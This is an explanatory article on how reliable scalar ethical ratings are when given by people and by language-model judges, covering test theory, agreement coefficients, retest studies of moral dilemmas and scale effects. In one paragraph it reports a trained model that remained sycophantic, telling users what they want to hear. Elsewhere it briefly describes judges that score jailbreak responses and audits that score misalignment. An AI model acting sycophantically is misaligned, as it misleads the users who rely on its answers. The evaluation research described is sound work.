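# How reliable are scalar ethical ratings from people and from model judges?

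## What is a scalar ethical rating, and how is its reliability measured?

A scalar ethical rating is a single number for how right, wrong or acceptable an act is. Psychologists have long collected such ratings from people. AI developers now collect them from language models too, and use them to train and test other models. An old question in psychological measurement is how much of a rating reflects the act, and how much reflects the rater, the scale or the day it was given.

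Suppose a woman finds a wallet on a train, takes the $80 inside, and posts the wallet back to its owner with the cards untouched. Five people rate her action from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy). Their ratings are 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5. A language model given the same instructions rates it 4.

The wallet and the six ratings are invented, but the scale is from *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), which used it to get acceptability ratings from seven language models and modelled it on scales from earlier studies. *Value Entanglement* (2026) had people give ratings on a longer scale, a slider from -10 (very morally wrong) to +10 (very morally virtuous).

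A model judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge" in the technical literature, is a language model prompted to score an act or a text. The judge's 4 for the wallet, compared with the people's average of 3, might mean that it rates this case slightly more leniently. The difference could also be random variation, and the judge might give a 2 on the next run. Or the judge might score everything a point higher than people do.

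### Where AI developers use the numbers

Some ratings come from labelled datasets. Social-Chemistry-101 is a crowdsourced corpus of judgments about everyday situations. Each record holds an action, a moral judgment score, an agreement score and a label from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) uses 251,334 of these judgments and combines the two scores into one value for how typical each action is of its moral category. It keeps only entries from a single annotator, so there is no second rating to check any of those judgments against. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) uses two similar datasets, the Commonsense Norm Bank and ETHICS. ETHICS is a benchmark of more than 130,000 scenarios in five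 areas of ethics.

Other ratings serve as rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b this way for 60 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 set the reward by checking each answer against a constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a judge scores responses in more detail, assigning each one a level on every item of a rubric, and adjustable weights set how much each item counts towards the reward. Many of the items are derived from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

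Model testing also uses scalar ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an audit in which one model probed the model under study in about 4,100 simulated sessions. A second model, Claude Mythos 5, scored the behaviour on several dozen dimensions, each with a maximum of 10. One dimension, "Misaligned with the constitution", covers actions that clearly violate the constitution's letter or spirit. The card reports the average score for each dimension over all the sessions.

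Anthropic warns that the absolute values are often hard to interpret. The judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finances also gets a score for political propaganda, and the average depends on which scenarios were included. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. Petri, the open-source toolbox it released in October 2025, works similarly, and the company has used it to help assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

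### True scores, reliability and validity

Classical test theory, the traditional framework for psychological measurement, starts from one equation:

$$X = T + E$$

Here $X$ is the rating somebody actually gives. $T$ is the true score, the average of the ratings that person would give if they could rate the same act over and over without remembering their earlier answers. $E$ is the error, the distance between this particular rating and that average. Across a set of acts, reliability is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from true scores:

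$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

If true scores have a variance of 3 and errors a variance of 1, reliability is 0.75. Researchers can't observe the true score $T$ directly, so they estimate reliability by collecting more than one rating of each act. They can ask the same rater again later, which gives test-retest reliability, or ask different raters and measure inter-rater agreement.

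The term "true score" can mislead in ethics, because a rater's true score may be morally wrong. Suppose a man thinks that stealing from strangers is fine, and he rates the wallet case 7 today, next month and the year after. His true score is 7 and his measurement error is zero, whether or not he is right.

Validity is whether a rating measures what people take it to measure. A reliable rating can be invalid, as in the example of the man with the wallet, but ratings that are mostly noise can't measure much of anything. Errors can also be systematic instead of random. One common source of systematic error is anchoring, in which a reference point, such as an earlier number, a label on the scale or the other cases in view, shifts the rating. If the same anchor is present on both occasions, the rater repeats the distorted number, and test-retest reliability looks excellent.

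*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which a language model became more consistent but kept faults that undermine the validity of its answers. The researchers extracted moral dilemmas from classic novels and trained the model to argue about them, with the model itself judging which of two arguments was better. On outside benchmarks, the trained model was more decisive, and its answers depended less on the order of the options. But it was still prone to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and still sensitive to how a question was framed. The model made choices rather than rating on a scale, but the lesson applies to ratings too, since a developer who optimises for repeatable answers may not make them more valid.

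Reliability also depends on which acts are rated, because they determine the true-score variance, $\mathrm{Var}(T)$. Suppose a judge's errors always have a variance of 1. If the acts range from murder to returning a library book late, with a true-score variance of 9, the judge's reliability is 0.90. If the set consists of closely balanced dilemmas with a true-score variance of 1, the same judge's reliability is 0.50.

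*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows, with an example from outside ethics, that a coefficient taken for a judge's reliability can instead reflect the answers being marked. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct mark for every item was known. KR-20, a coefficient for how consistently a set of yes/no items ranks the things scored, was 0.5223 on the judge's marks and 0.5231 on the correct marks. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, changing the spread of the answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

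Zhu concludes that any statement about the judge itself needs either correct answers to compare with or a design that varies the scorer. For moral ratings, only the second is really available, because the "ground truth" that researchers compare a judge with is nearly always other people's ratings.

### What the steps on a scale mean

An ordinal scale gives only an order, so a 5 is more acceptable than a 4, and a 4 than a 3, but the two steps may differ in size. On an interval scale the steps are equal, as with degrees Celsius. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense, as with weight. The slider from -10 to +10 has a zero in the middle, but its instructions define only the two ends, so a +8 doesn't necessarily mean twice as virtuous as a +4. Researchers who want ratios sometimes use magnitude estimation, in which people rate an act as a multiple of a stated reference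 case.

Scores on most moral rating scales can safely be treated as ordinal, meaning that they give a ranking, but it is only an assumption that they are interval, meaning that equal gaps between scores represent equal differences. For example, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses a judge to score a model's responses to jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into helping with something harmful) from 1 to 10, with higher scores worse. The scale labels, the words attached to the points, put a clear refusal at 1, hedged and partial leaks at 2 to 4, meaningful partial assistance at 5 to 7, and concrete, usable help at 8 to 10. Nobody has shown that the difference in severity between 1 and 4 equals the difference between 6 and 9, and it would be surprising if it did.

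Averaging ratings assumes that the steps between them are equal. Suppose model P gets harm ratings of 1 and 9 on two requests, and model Q gets two 6s. P averages 5 and Q averages 6, so Q looks worse. If the top labels 8, 9 and 10 become 18, 19 and 20, the order of the categories stays the same, so the new numbers are equally valid on an ordinal scale. But P now averages 10 while Q still averages 6, so P looks worse. The spacing of the numbers has therefore determined the answer to a moral question, whether one full recipe for harm outweighs two half-recipes. A median, or the share of answers above some label, depends much less on the spacing. Researchers average anyway, which is tolerable when the conclusion stays the same under a reasonable change of spacing.

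Sometimes even the order of the ratings is doubtful. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) compares models with public opinion using, among other data, a 2013 Pew survey of 39 countries. It codes "morally acceptable" as +1, "morally unacceptable" as -1, and both "not a moral issue" and non-responses as 0, then averages by country and topic. A country would therefore score 0 on a practice if its people were evenly split between acceptable and unacceptable, if they all thought it was not a moral issue, or if none of them answered.

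### Correlation and agreement

Suppose the ratings do behave like an interval scale. Rater A gives five acts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and rater B gives the same acts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The Pearson correlation, the usual measure of how two sets of numbers move together, is 1, the highest possible value, even though B rates every act two points higher than A.

To capture that, researchers use an intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, in its absolute-agreement form. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied it to scores from twelve graduate students and six language models. The underlying model splits each rating into four parts:

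$$Y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$Y_{ij}$ is the rating that rater $j$ gives item $i$. The overall average is $\mu$, and $\alpha_i$ is how far item $i$ lies above or below it. The rater's general mildness or harshness is $\beta_j$. What remains is $\varepsilon_{ij}$, the residual error. Call the variances of the last three parts $\sigma^2_I$, $\sigma^2_R$ and $\sigma^2_E$. The reliability of a single rater is then

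$$\mathrm{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_I}{\sigma^2_I + \sigma^2_R + \sigma^2_E}$$

and the reliability of a panel, meaning the average of $k$ raters, is

$$\mathrm{ICC}(A,k) = \frac{\sigma^2_I}{\sigma^2_I + (\sigma^2_R + \sigma^2_E)/k}$$

Averaging shrinks the raters' quirks by a factor of $k$ and leaves the differences between items alone. Write $r$ for the single-rater value, and a line of algebra turns the second formula into the Spearman-Brown formula:

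$$\mathrm{ICC}(A,k) = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

In practice researchers estimate the three variances from mean squares, which are sums of squared deviations divided by their degrees of freedom. There is one mean square for items ($MS_I$), one for raters ($MS_R$) and one for the residual error ($MS_E$). With $n$ items and $k$ raters, the formulas that Li and colleagues use amount to putting these estimates into the two ICCs above:

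$$\sigma^2_I \approx \frac{MS_I - MS_E}{k}, \qquad \sigma^2_R \approx \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{n}, \qquad \sigma^2_E \approx MS_E$$

For A and B, the average ratings of the five acts are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the overall average is 4. The squared deviations sum to 10. Multiplying by two raters and dividing by 4 degrees of freedom gives $MS_I = 5$. The raters' own averages are 3 and 5, so their squared deviations sum to 2. Multiplying by five items and dividing by 1 degree of freedom gives $MS_R = 10$. Differences between items and between raters account for all the variation, so $MS_E = 0$. The estimated variances are therefore 5/2 = 2.5 for items, 10/5 = 2 for raters and 0 for error. The single-rater ICC is 2.5/(2.5 + 2) = 5/9, or 0.56. For a panel of both raters, it is 2.5/(2.5 + 1) = 5/7, or 0.71, which matches the result of applying the Spearman-Brown formula to 5/9.

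The right measure depends on how the ratings will be used. If a developer wants only to rank the five acts, A and B are interchangeable, and the correlation of 1 is the right measure. If the developer discards everything rated below 4, they would keep two acts using A's ratings and four using B's. Training can depend on either relative or absolute ratings. Khursheed and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of other answers to the same prompt, so a judge that rated every answer two points too high would do no harm there. A fixed cut-off applied to the same judge's scores would accept some answers that should be rejected.

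The Spearman-Brown formula can also estimate a single rater's reliability from a panel's. Li and colleagues found a reliability of 0.949 for a panel of twelve students who rated 25 moral scenarios from the MoralChoice benchmark on a scale from 0 to 5. That implies a reliability of about 0.61 for one student working alone. A paper that reports only the panel's reliability can give the impression that any one student's ratings would have been enough. Researchers can use the same formula to calculate how many raters they need to reach a target reliability.

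But averaging cancels only the errors that raters don't share. If all twelve students misread a scenario in the same way, the error shifts the item's average and becomes part of $\alpha_i$, where it can make the panel look more reliable. Shared errors are a greater concern for panels of language models, which may have learned from much the same text, and greater still when the "raters" are repeated runs of one model. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, computed an ICC of this last kind from 50 scores per response by the same judge. It is useful for measuring how much a judge's scores vary from run to run, but it cannot reveal a bias present in all 50 runs.

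An ICC also depends on how widely the items' scores are spread. Li and colleagues compared their students' average scores with their models' average scores on two benchmarks unrelated to morals, one for sentence similarity and one for summary quality. The typical gap was almost the same on both, about a tenth of the scale, but the ICC was 0.91 for sentence similarity and 0.58 for summaries. An ICC weighs disagreement against how much the items differ, so the same gap lowers it more when the items are similar.

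Cohen's kappa, another common coefficient, measures agreement between two raters who sort items into categories. It corrects their raw agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance: $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$. Yagubyan reports two model judges that agreed on 76% of comparisons of general answer quality but had a kappa of only 0.51, because they would have agreed on roughly half by chance. In its basic form, kappa gives a disagreement between 3 and 4 the same weight as one between 1 and 7.

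Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of raters and with missing ratings. Researchers choose how to measure the distance between two ratings, so it works for categorical, ordinal or interval scales.

For A and B, kappa is -0.14, slightly worse than chance, because they never give the same rating. Alpha with interval distances is 0.40. The same ten ratings can therefore give 1, 0.56, 0.40 or -0.14 depending on the coefficient, so "the raters agreed at 0.6" means little without the coefficient's name.

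### When the disagreement is about values

Everything so far would also apply to ratings of essays or wine. Ethics adds a difficulty because the residual $\varepsilon_{ij}$ includes both a rater's slips and any view of a particular act that only that rater holds.

Two more hypothetical raters, C and D, use the 1 to 7 scale of acceptability. Both give 7 to pulling a child out of a river and 1 to torturing a dog for fun. C gives 6 to helping a terminally ill parent die and 2 to eating factory-farmed meat, while D gives them 2 and 6, respectively. Neither rater is harsher overall, and the single-rater ICC is 0.45.

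C and D may have given these ratings because they hold opposite, long-held convictions, in which case each would give the same ratings again at any time. Or both may have found the two contested questions hard and answered more or less at random, in which case they would swap ratings next week. The ICC is 0.45 either way, because the formula uses only the eight ratings. If the answers were random, the disagreement is noise, and averaging over more people would remove it. If they reflect convictions, averaging produces a 4 for both acts, a rating that neither person gave and both would reject.

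If C and D give the same ratings when asked again a month later, carelessness is a poor explanation for their disagreement. But they may still not differ in values. D may have pictured a parent under pressure from greedy heirs, or may not know how factory farms treat animals, and would keep giving the same ratings as long as the misunderstanding lasted. People may also use the scale differently. Comparing group averages therefore requires equal intercepts, meaning that people in different groups who hold the same view give the same rating on average. A reliability coefficient can't distinguish between these possibilities, so a researcher has to ask people for their reasons or vary the wording of the case.

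A high coefficient is also inconclusive. Twelve graduate students may agree closely because the answer is clear or because they have similar backgrounds. Li and colleagues caution that their own ratings reflect one particular set of annotators and may not generalise to wider moral norms.

Some developers deliberately build disagreement into their rating panels. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses as its reward the mean score of eight model jurors, who judge whether a model's behaviour fits its stated policy. Four of the jurors are instructed to reason from a particular moral theory: utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics or care ethics. When the utilitarian and deontological jurors disagree about an answer, both may be following their instructions correctly. An ICC computed across all eight jurors would still count that disagreement as unreliability.

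## How consistently do people rate the same act?

Psychologists have used moral ratings for decades, but until recently they rarely asked the same people to rate the same acts twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, knew of only one direct test before their own. They used six well-known sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save five others, and asked whether the agent should do it. The scale ran from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with "Neither" at 4. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 288 participants, nearly all from the UK, who answered twice, 6 to 8 days apart. They changed the characters' names the second time so that fewer people would recognise the stories.

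### The same person, a week later

Almost half of the ratings (49%) changed, by 1.93 points on average. Counting the ratings that stayed the same, the average change was a little under one point. In 14% of cases the person crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or back, which is more serious than wavering between 5 and 6. These reversals averaged 3.56 points, more than half the length of the scale. Only 5% of participants gave all six dilemmas the same rating both times, though 46% never crossed the midpoint.

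The overall retest correlation was 0.66, and correlations for single dilemmas ranged from 0.55 to 0.74. These correlations compare people within one dilemma at a time, so a high value means that the people who most opposed a killing in the first week also opposed it most in the second. They don't measure how reliably one person's ratings separate worse acts from better ones, which is usually what a developer scoring AI responses wants to know. That reliability is probably higher for any set of acts ranging from trivial to monstrous.

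The Transplant dilemma usually has a surgeon kill a healthy person for their organs. Only 30% of its ratings changed, the fewest of the six dilemmas, yet its correlation of 0.61 was below average. Presumably almost everyone gave ratings near the "should not" end both times, so there were few lasting differences between people to produce a higher correlation.

People may change a rating because they have thought the case over, or argued about it with a friend, and come to a better view. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought people back for a third round after another 6 to 8 days, and 241 gave usable answers. Ratings were slightly steadier between the second and third rounds: the correlation was 0.74, 43% of ratings changed and 12% crossed the midpoint. But people who had changed a rating once hadn't settled into a new view. They had about three times the odds of changing it again,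 and those who had reversed a rating had nearly five times the odds of reversing it again.

A change made for good reasons should last, so the researchers count a second change as evidence against the idea that people had good reasons for the first. Random noise would also produce second changes. For example, a woman whose settled rating is 5 and who answers 5, 2 and 5 has changed twice because of one stray answer.

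The participants' own accounts also suggest that most changes in rating did not come from reconsidering the dilemmas. In the third round, 46.5% said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study, and 16.2% said they had changed their mind about at least one as a result. People who reported a change of mind made 16.7% of the rating changes between the first two rounds, so they shifted their ratings hardly more than anyone else. Questionnaires on open-minded thinking and on the enjoyment of hard thinking did not predict who would shift, and neither did a test of resisting tempting wrong answers. People are poor at reporting their own reasoning, and the second questionnaire had low internal consistency, so these measures may have missed some considered changes, but probably not enough to make them the majority.

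Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report that the earlier test, by Helzer and colleagues (2017), also found a correlation of 0.66. Helzer and colleagues asked for yes/no verdicts on five sacrificial dilemmas, repeated the questions at least 8 days later, and correlated each person's average answer across the two sessions. The match is partly a coincidence, because averaging five answers can hide a lot of wavering on each. The retest correlation of a single yes/no answer is somewhere between 0.28 and 0.66. The lower figure comes from running the Spearman-Brown formula backwards, and assumes that only a general leaning for or against sacrifice persists between sessions. If people instead have a separate fixed view of each dilemma and no general leaning, averaging adds nothing and the correlation for a single answer is also 0.66.

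People are about as consistent when they answer questionnaires on general moral principles, even though the questions are easier. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has people rate their agreement with short statements about each kind of concern in moral foundations theory. Graham and colleagues (2011) found retest correlations from 0.68 for fairness to 0.82 for purity. Curry and colleagues (2019) found lower ones with the same questionnaire, from 0.46 for fairness to 0.75 for purity. The correlation may be highest for purity because people hold their views on it more firmly, or because they differ more from one another on it, as they would in a sample of both devout and secular people. Retest correlations for older instruments that score people's level of moral reasoning range from 0.44 to 0.72.

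*Moralized Rationality* reports a retest correlation of 0.77 for a questionnaire measuring how far people treat reliance on logic and evidence as a moral matter. The correlation was 0.75 for people asked again after two months and 0.79 for people asked again after four. If views were drifting, it should have been lower after four months. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation therefore seems to be present however soon people are asked again.

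Repeating a question within a single session may measure memory, because people who have only just answered tend to stick to their answer. *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* (Andrejević, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier experiments in which people who could reconsider immediately, with no new information, reversed their verdict in 1.2% to 4.8% of trials. In the sacrificial dilemmas, the reversal rate after a week was 14%.

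Psychologists often call a retest correlation above 0.70 adequate, and by that standard these numbers would be borderline adequate. Whether they are good enough depends on the use. For example, some researchers have classified people as utilitarians or deontologists based on one dilemma, and about one person in seven would switch categories the following week.

### Different people, the same act

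Agreement between people is lower, and estimates of it vary widely. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans each rated the acceptability of 12 uses of AI from a set of 100, which ranged from thanking an assistant to letting a system set criminal sentences. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies to people in distress on eight factors of safety and quality.

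In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas and chose which action was preferable and, separately, which was best for a particular person in the story. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses 51,776 verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. For comparison, *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) gives figures for WordSim, a benchmark on which people rate how similar two words are.

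In the table, "calc." marks values worked out from the published figures. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| What people judged | Scale | Raters per item | One rater | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI (Eriksson and colleagues) | Acceptability, 1 to 7 | About 71 | ICC 0.37 | 0.98 (calc.) |
| Chatbot replies on mental health (Jafari and colleagues) | Safety and quality, 1 to 5 | 3 psychiatrists | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
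| Preferable action in a dilemma (*Moral Safety in LLMs*) | Choice of action | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.32 and 0.36 | – |
| Best action for one person, same dilemmas | Choice of action | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.92 | – |
| Conduct described on a forum (Russo and colleagues) | Acceptable or not | About 32 | About 0.33 (calc.) | 0.94 (calc.) |
| Similarity of two words (*k-Rater Reliability*) | Numerical rating | 13 | ICC 0.59 | 0.95 (calc.) |

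The forum figure is derived from consensus scores. Russo and colleagues score each dilemma from 0.5 (an even split) to 1.0 (unanimity), and report almost equal numbers of dilemmas in each band of that range. If the share of "acceptable" verdicts is spread evenly from 0 to 1, its variance between dilemmas is 1/12 and the total variance of a single yes/no verdict is 1/4, which gives a ratio of one third.

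One ordinary rater's reliability on broad questions of right and wrong is around a third. The twelve graduate students in the grading-scale study by Li and colleagues did better, at about 0.61 each, but they were a narrow group rating 25 scenarios. Eriksson and colleagues take their 0.37 as a sign that people widely share these judgments. That is a generous reading, since 63% of the variance comes from other sources. But the public's average rating, with about 71 raters per item, is almost perfectly repeatable, in the sense that a new sample of Americans would rank the uses of AI in nearly the same order.

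Few datasets for training or testing AI have 71 raters per item. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) asked 247 people in the UK to rate, on a 5-point scale, whether associations that language models make in stories, such as between a religion and a profession, reinforce a harmful stereotype. Each of the 1,580 associations got 7.9 ratings on average and counted as harmful if its median rating was 4 or more. The association between city dwellers and childlessness averaged 4.29, while the one between Jewish characters and business, finance and law averaged 3.86.

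British raters may find the first more harmful, but I would not rely on that, and neither should a developer. Suppose ratings of the same item typically differ from their mean by 1.2 points, an ordinary spread for a 5-point scale. The average of eight ratings would then have a standard error of about 0.4, as large as the gap.

The psychiatrists' disagreement is the most troubling, because they had similar training and shared a rubric they had calibrated beforehand. Even the average of all three psychiatrists' scores has a reliability of at most 0.56. On one factor, Krippendorff's alpha was -0.203. A negative alpha means that two scores for the same reply were further apart, on average, than two scores picked at random from all the replies. One consistently harsh rater can cause this. If one psychiatrist gives nearly everything a 2 and another gives nearly everything a 4, their scores for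 the same reply usually differ, while two scores picked at random often come from the same person and match. Jafari and colleagues found consistent differences in harshness of up to 1.69 points on the 5-point scale.

### Where people disagree

Disagreement is concentrated in hard cases, as expected, but the difference between hard and easy cases is surprisingly large. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like the years of life they stood to gain, their time on the waiting list and how many elderly relatives depended on them. In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. Participants made choices rather than giving ratings, but the repetition makes the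 data unusually informative.

Three pairs were meant to be easy, and over 99% of answers agreed on each. In the other three, the favoured patient got 53%, 63% and 72% of the choices.

People also agree less when they have to weigh one person's interests against other people's. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, annotators answered two questions about the same 100 dilemmas. Their kappa was 0.92 on what would be best for one person, but about a third on what should be done.

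It is harder to tell whether agreement depends on the kind of moral concern. *Just wrong?* took standard puzzles from moral psychology to non-Western samples. In its first study, of 42 people, 88% called a case of cannibalism wrong, 60% a case of incest, and 21% the case of Heinz, who steals a drug to save his dying wife. In a later study of 181 people, the figures were 80% for cannibalism, 64% for incest and 72% for Heinz. These results don't establish that people agree more about purity than about other concerns. The stories also differ in more than their theme, since Heinz has a much better excuse than the cannibal.

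People don't agree more when the stakes are higher. Jafari and colleagues found that raters disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm and agreed most about replies on attention-deficit disorder, where the official guidelines are less prescriptive.

Researchers can therefore change the measured reliability a good deal, without meaning to, through their choice of cases. In the kidney data, if each choice is scored as 1 for patient A and 0 for patient B, the share of the variance that lies between the pairs is roughly what a single-rater ICC measures. That share is 98% for the three easy pairs, 3% for the three contested pairs, and 49% for all six together, even though the same people rated all the pairs in the same fortnight.

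Even the 98% depends on which patient each easy pair happened to favour. Two favoured patient A and one favoured patient B. If all three had favoured A, agreement would still have been above 99%, but the share would have dropped to almost nothing because there would have been no differences between the pairs to detect.

Researchers often have good reasons to select cases by how they expect people to rate them. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* used 20 scenarios that its designers expected people to find immoral and 20 that they expected people to find moral, because a study of emotions needed clear examples of both. On a scale from -3 to +3 with no zero, raters put 93% of the first set on the immoral side and 88% of the second on the moral side. Using these results as evidence of how far people agree about ethics would be close to circular, since the scenarios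 were chosen for the ratings they were expected to get.

The choice of raters has a similar effect. Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately recruited raters from one country because they expected a global panel to give polarised ratings and dilute the signal.

### Careless raters or different values

As the example of raters C and D showed, asking the same people again helps to separate carelessness from conviction. To estimate how much lasts and how much doesn't, add an occasion $t$ to the model from the previous section and split its residual error in two:

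$$Y_{ijt} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s lasting view of act $i$, over and above their general harshness $\beta_j$, and $e_{ijt}$ is whatever was peculiar to that day. Look at one act at a time, so that $\alpha_i$ is constant. The correlation across people between two occasions is then

$$r = \frac{\sigma^2_R + \sigma^2_\gamma}{\sigma^2_R + \sigma^2_\gamma + \sigma^2_e}$$

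where $\sigma^2_R$ is the variance of $\beta_j$ and the other two are the variances of $\gamma_{ij}$ and $e_{ijt}$. This is exactly the correlation that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong computed for each dilemma. Their 0.66, besides being a middling score for stability, is an estimate of how much of the disagreement between people is still there a week later, namely about two thirds.

The same split may well not hold for the uses of AI, because the material is so different. If it did, the uses themselves would account for 37% of the variance in those ratings, lasting differences between people for about 42%, and day-to-day noise for about 21%.

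The contested kidney cases support the same conclusion. In the closest one, patient A got 53% of all choices. If each person had picked A 53% of the time, their more frequent choice would have made up about 60% of their 20 answers by chance. It actually made up 86%. So most people mostly kept to one answer, and the near-even split came largely from disagreement between people.

Boerstler and colleagues also ran a broader comparison. They fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then checked how often two models would pick the same patient across every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed 80% of the time, and models of different people agreed 73% of the time. The researchers were surprised that people agreed with themselves so little more than with other people.

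The measured gap almost certainly understates the true difference. The researchers fitted each same-person model to one session of 60 choices, but each different-person model to all of a person's sessions, so the same-person models contain more statistical noise. To measure that noise, they simulated a participant who always followed a fixed rule, and even its session models agreed only 89% of the time. The 80% is therefore best read as 9 points below what a perfectly consistent person would achieve.

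When people changed their answers to the same case, the cause seems to have been indecision over near ties rather than carelessness. In all three contested cases, they took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 in the closest case). They were also more consistent when their other choices suggested that they clearly favored one patient. A person who finds two patients equally deserving can alternate between them without changing their view.

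On a rating scale, such a person can answer "Neither", so the reversals in the sacrificial dilemmas are harder to excuse. Someone near the midpoint might switch sides by moving from 3 to 5, but the average reversal was 3.56 points.

People are also inconsistent in different ways. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the case. The researchers then sorted participants by the stability of their answers and of the weights they seemed to give to the patients' features. They split each measure at the median, so "unstable" means only less stable than the typical participant.

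Most people were stable in both their answers and their weights (147) or unstable in both (153). The 55 with unstable answers but stable weights behaved like people with a fixed outlook who waver on close calls. The outlooks of the 153 seemed to change, and a model trained on one such person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than a model trained on someone stable in both.

The steadiest group relied on fewer and fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone can't show whether these participants were getting tired or working out what they really cared about. A developer should ignore changes caused by tiredness but learn from those that reflect clearer priorities.

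Researchers can also tell values from noise by looking for a pattern in ratings of many related acts. Andrejević and colleagues had 313 people watch someone share out $10 and judge each offer on a continuous scale from morally good to bad. They then revealed how generous the recipient had been to somebody else, and asked again. People's ratings followed recognisable norms, such as equality or generosity, and most people switched to a related norm that took account of the new information.

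Raters disagreed about stingy offers. A substantial minority did not condemn a low offer until they knew whether the recipient deserved better, and another minority was lenient on both questions. A neutral rating of a $1 offer could therefore mean "this is fine" or "I don't know enough yet", and only answers to the second question showed which.

Jafari and colleagues asked their three psychiatrists to explain their ratings. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave weight to cultural background. The researchers conclude that the disagreement reflects clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. The interviews make that plausible, but with only one rater per philosophy, it is hard to tell a school of thought from a personal habit. The researchers also didn't have the psychiatrists score the same replies again, so some of the differences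 may have been noise, even though the explanations were coherent, because people can give reasons for almost any score they are told is theirs.

Consistency can also be checked within a single session. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) did this for ratings of emotions, not morals. Each participant rated 30 scenarios on 17 dimensions. Agreement between raters was modest, with an ICC of 0.441 for the average of 3.7 raters' ratings, or about 0.18 for a single rater. The researchers then split each person's scenarios randomly into two halves and checked whether the person differed from the consensus in the same way in both. The correlation was 0.659, compared with almost zero when they shuffled the raters' identities, so much of the apparent noise between people came from consistent differences between them.

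The same split-half analysis could be run on an existing dataset of moral ratings in which each person rates a few dozen items, without collecting new answers. It still wouldn't separate people's values from their habits in using the scale. A rater who avoids the ends of every scale will differ from the consensus in the same way in both halves, and again if retested a week later, whatever they think of the acts.

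## How much do the scale and the surrounding cases change a person's rating?

Raters' habits matter more because people interpret the ends of a scale differently. "Extremely wrong" could mean as wrong as anything a person can do, or as wrong as pranks get, and a rater has to choose one meaning before giving a number, usually without noticing. Chituc (2025) compares this to everyday adjectives, since someone who says they have a small house and a big dog doesn't mean that the dog is larger than the house.

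This is an old problem in psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities. In *Absolute judgments are relative*, Lockhead (2004) argues that people judge the loudness of a tone or the intensity of a shock against its surroundings and their own memories, rather than reporting it directly as classical psychophysicists assumed.

### Range and rank

Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, gives a formula for the effect of the surrounding cases, known as range-frequency theory:

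$$J_i = wR_i + (1-w)F_i$$

$J_i$ is the judgment of case $i$, from 0 to 1. $R_i$ is the case's position in the range, which is 0 for the mildest case in view and 1 for the worst. $F_i$ is its rank, measured here as the share of the other cases that are milder. The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, sets how much position counts relative to rank. Multiplying $J_i$ by 6 and adding 1 turns it into a rating from 1 to 7.

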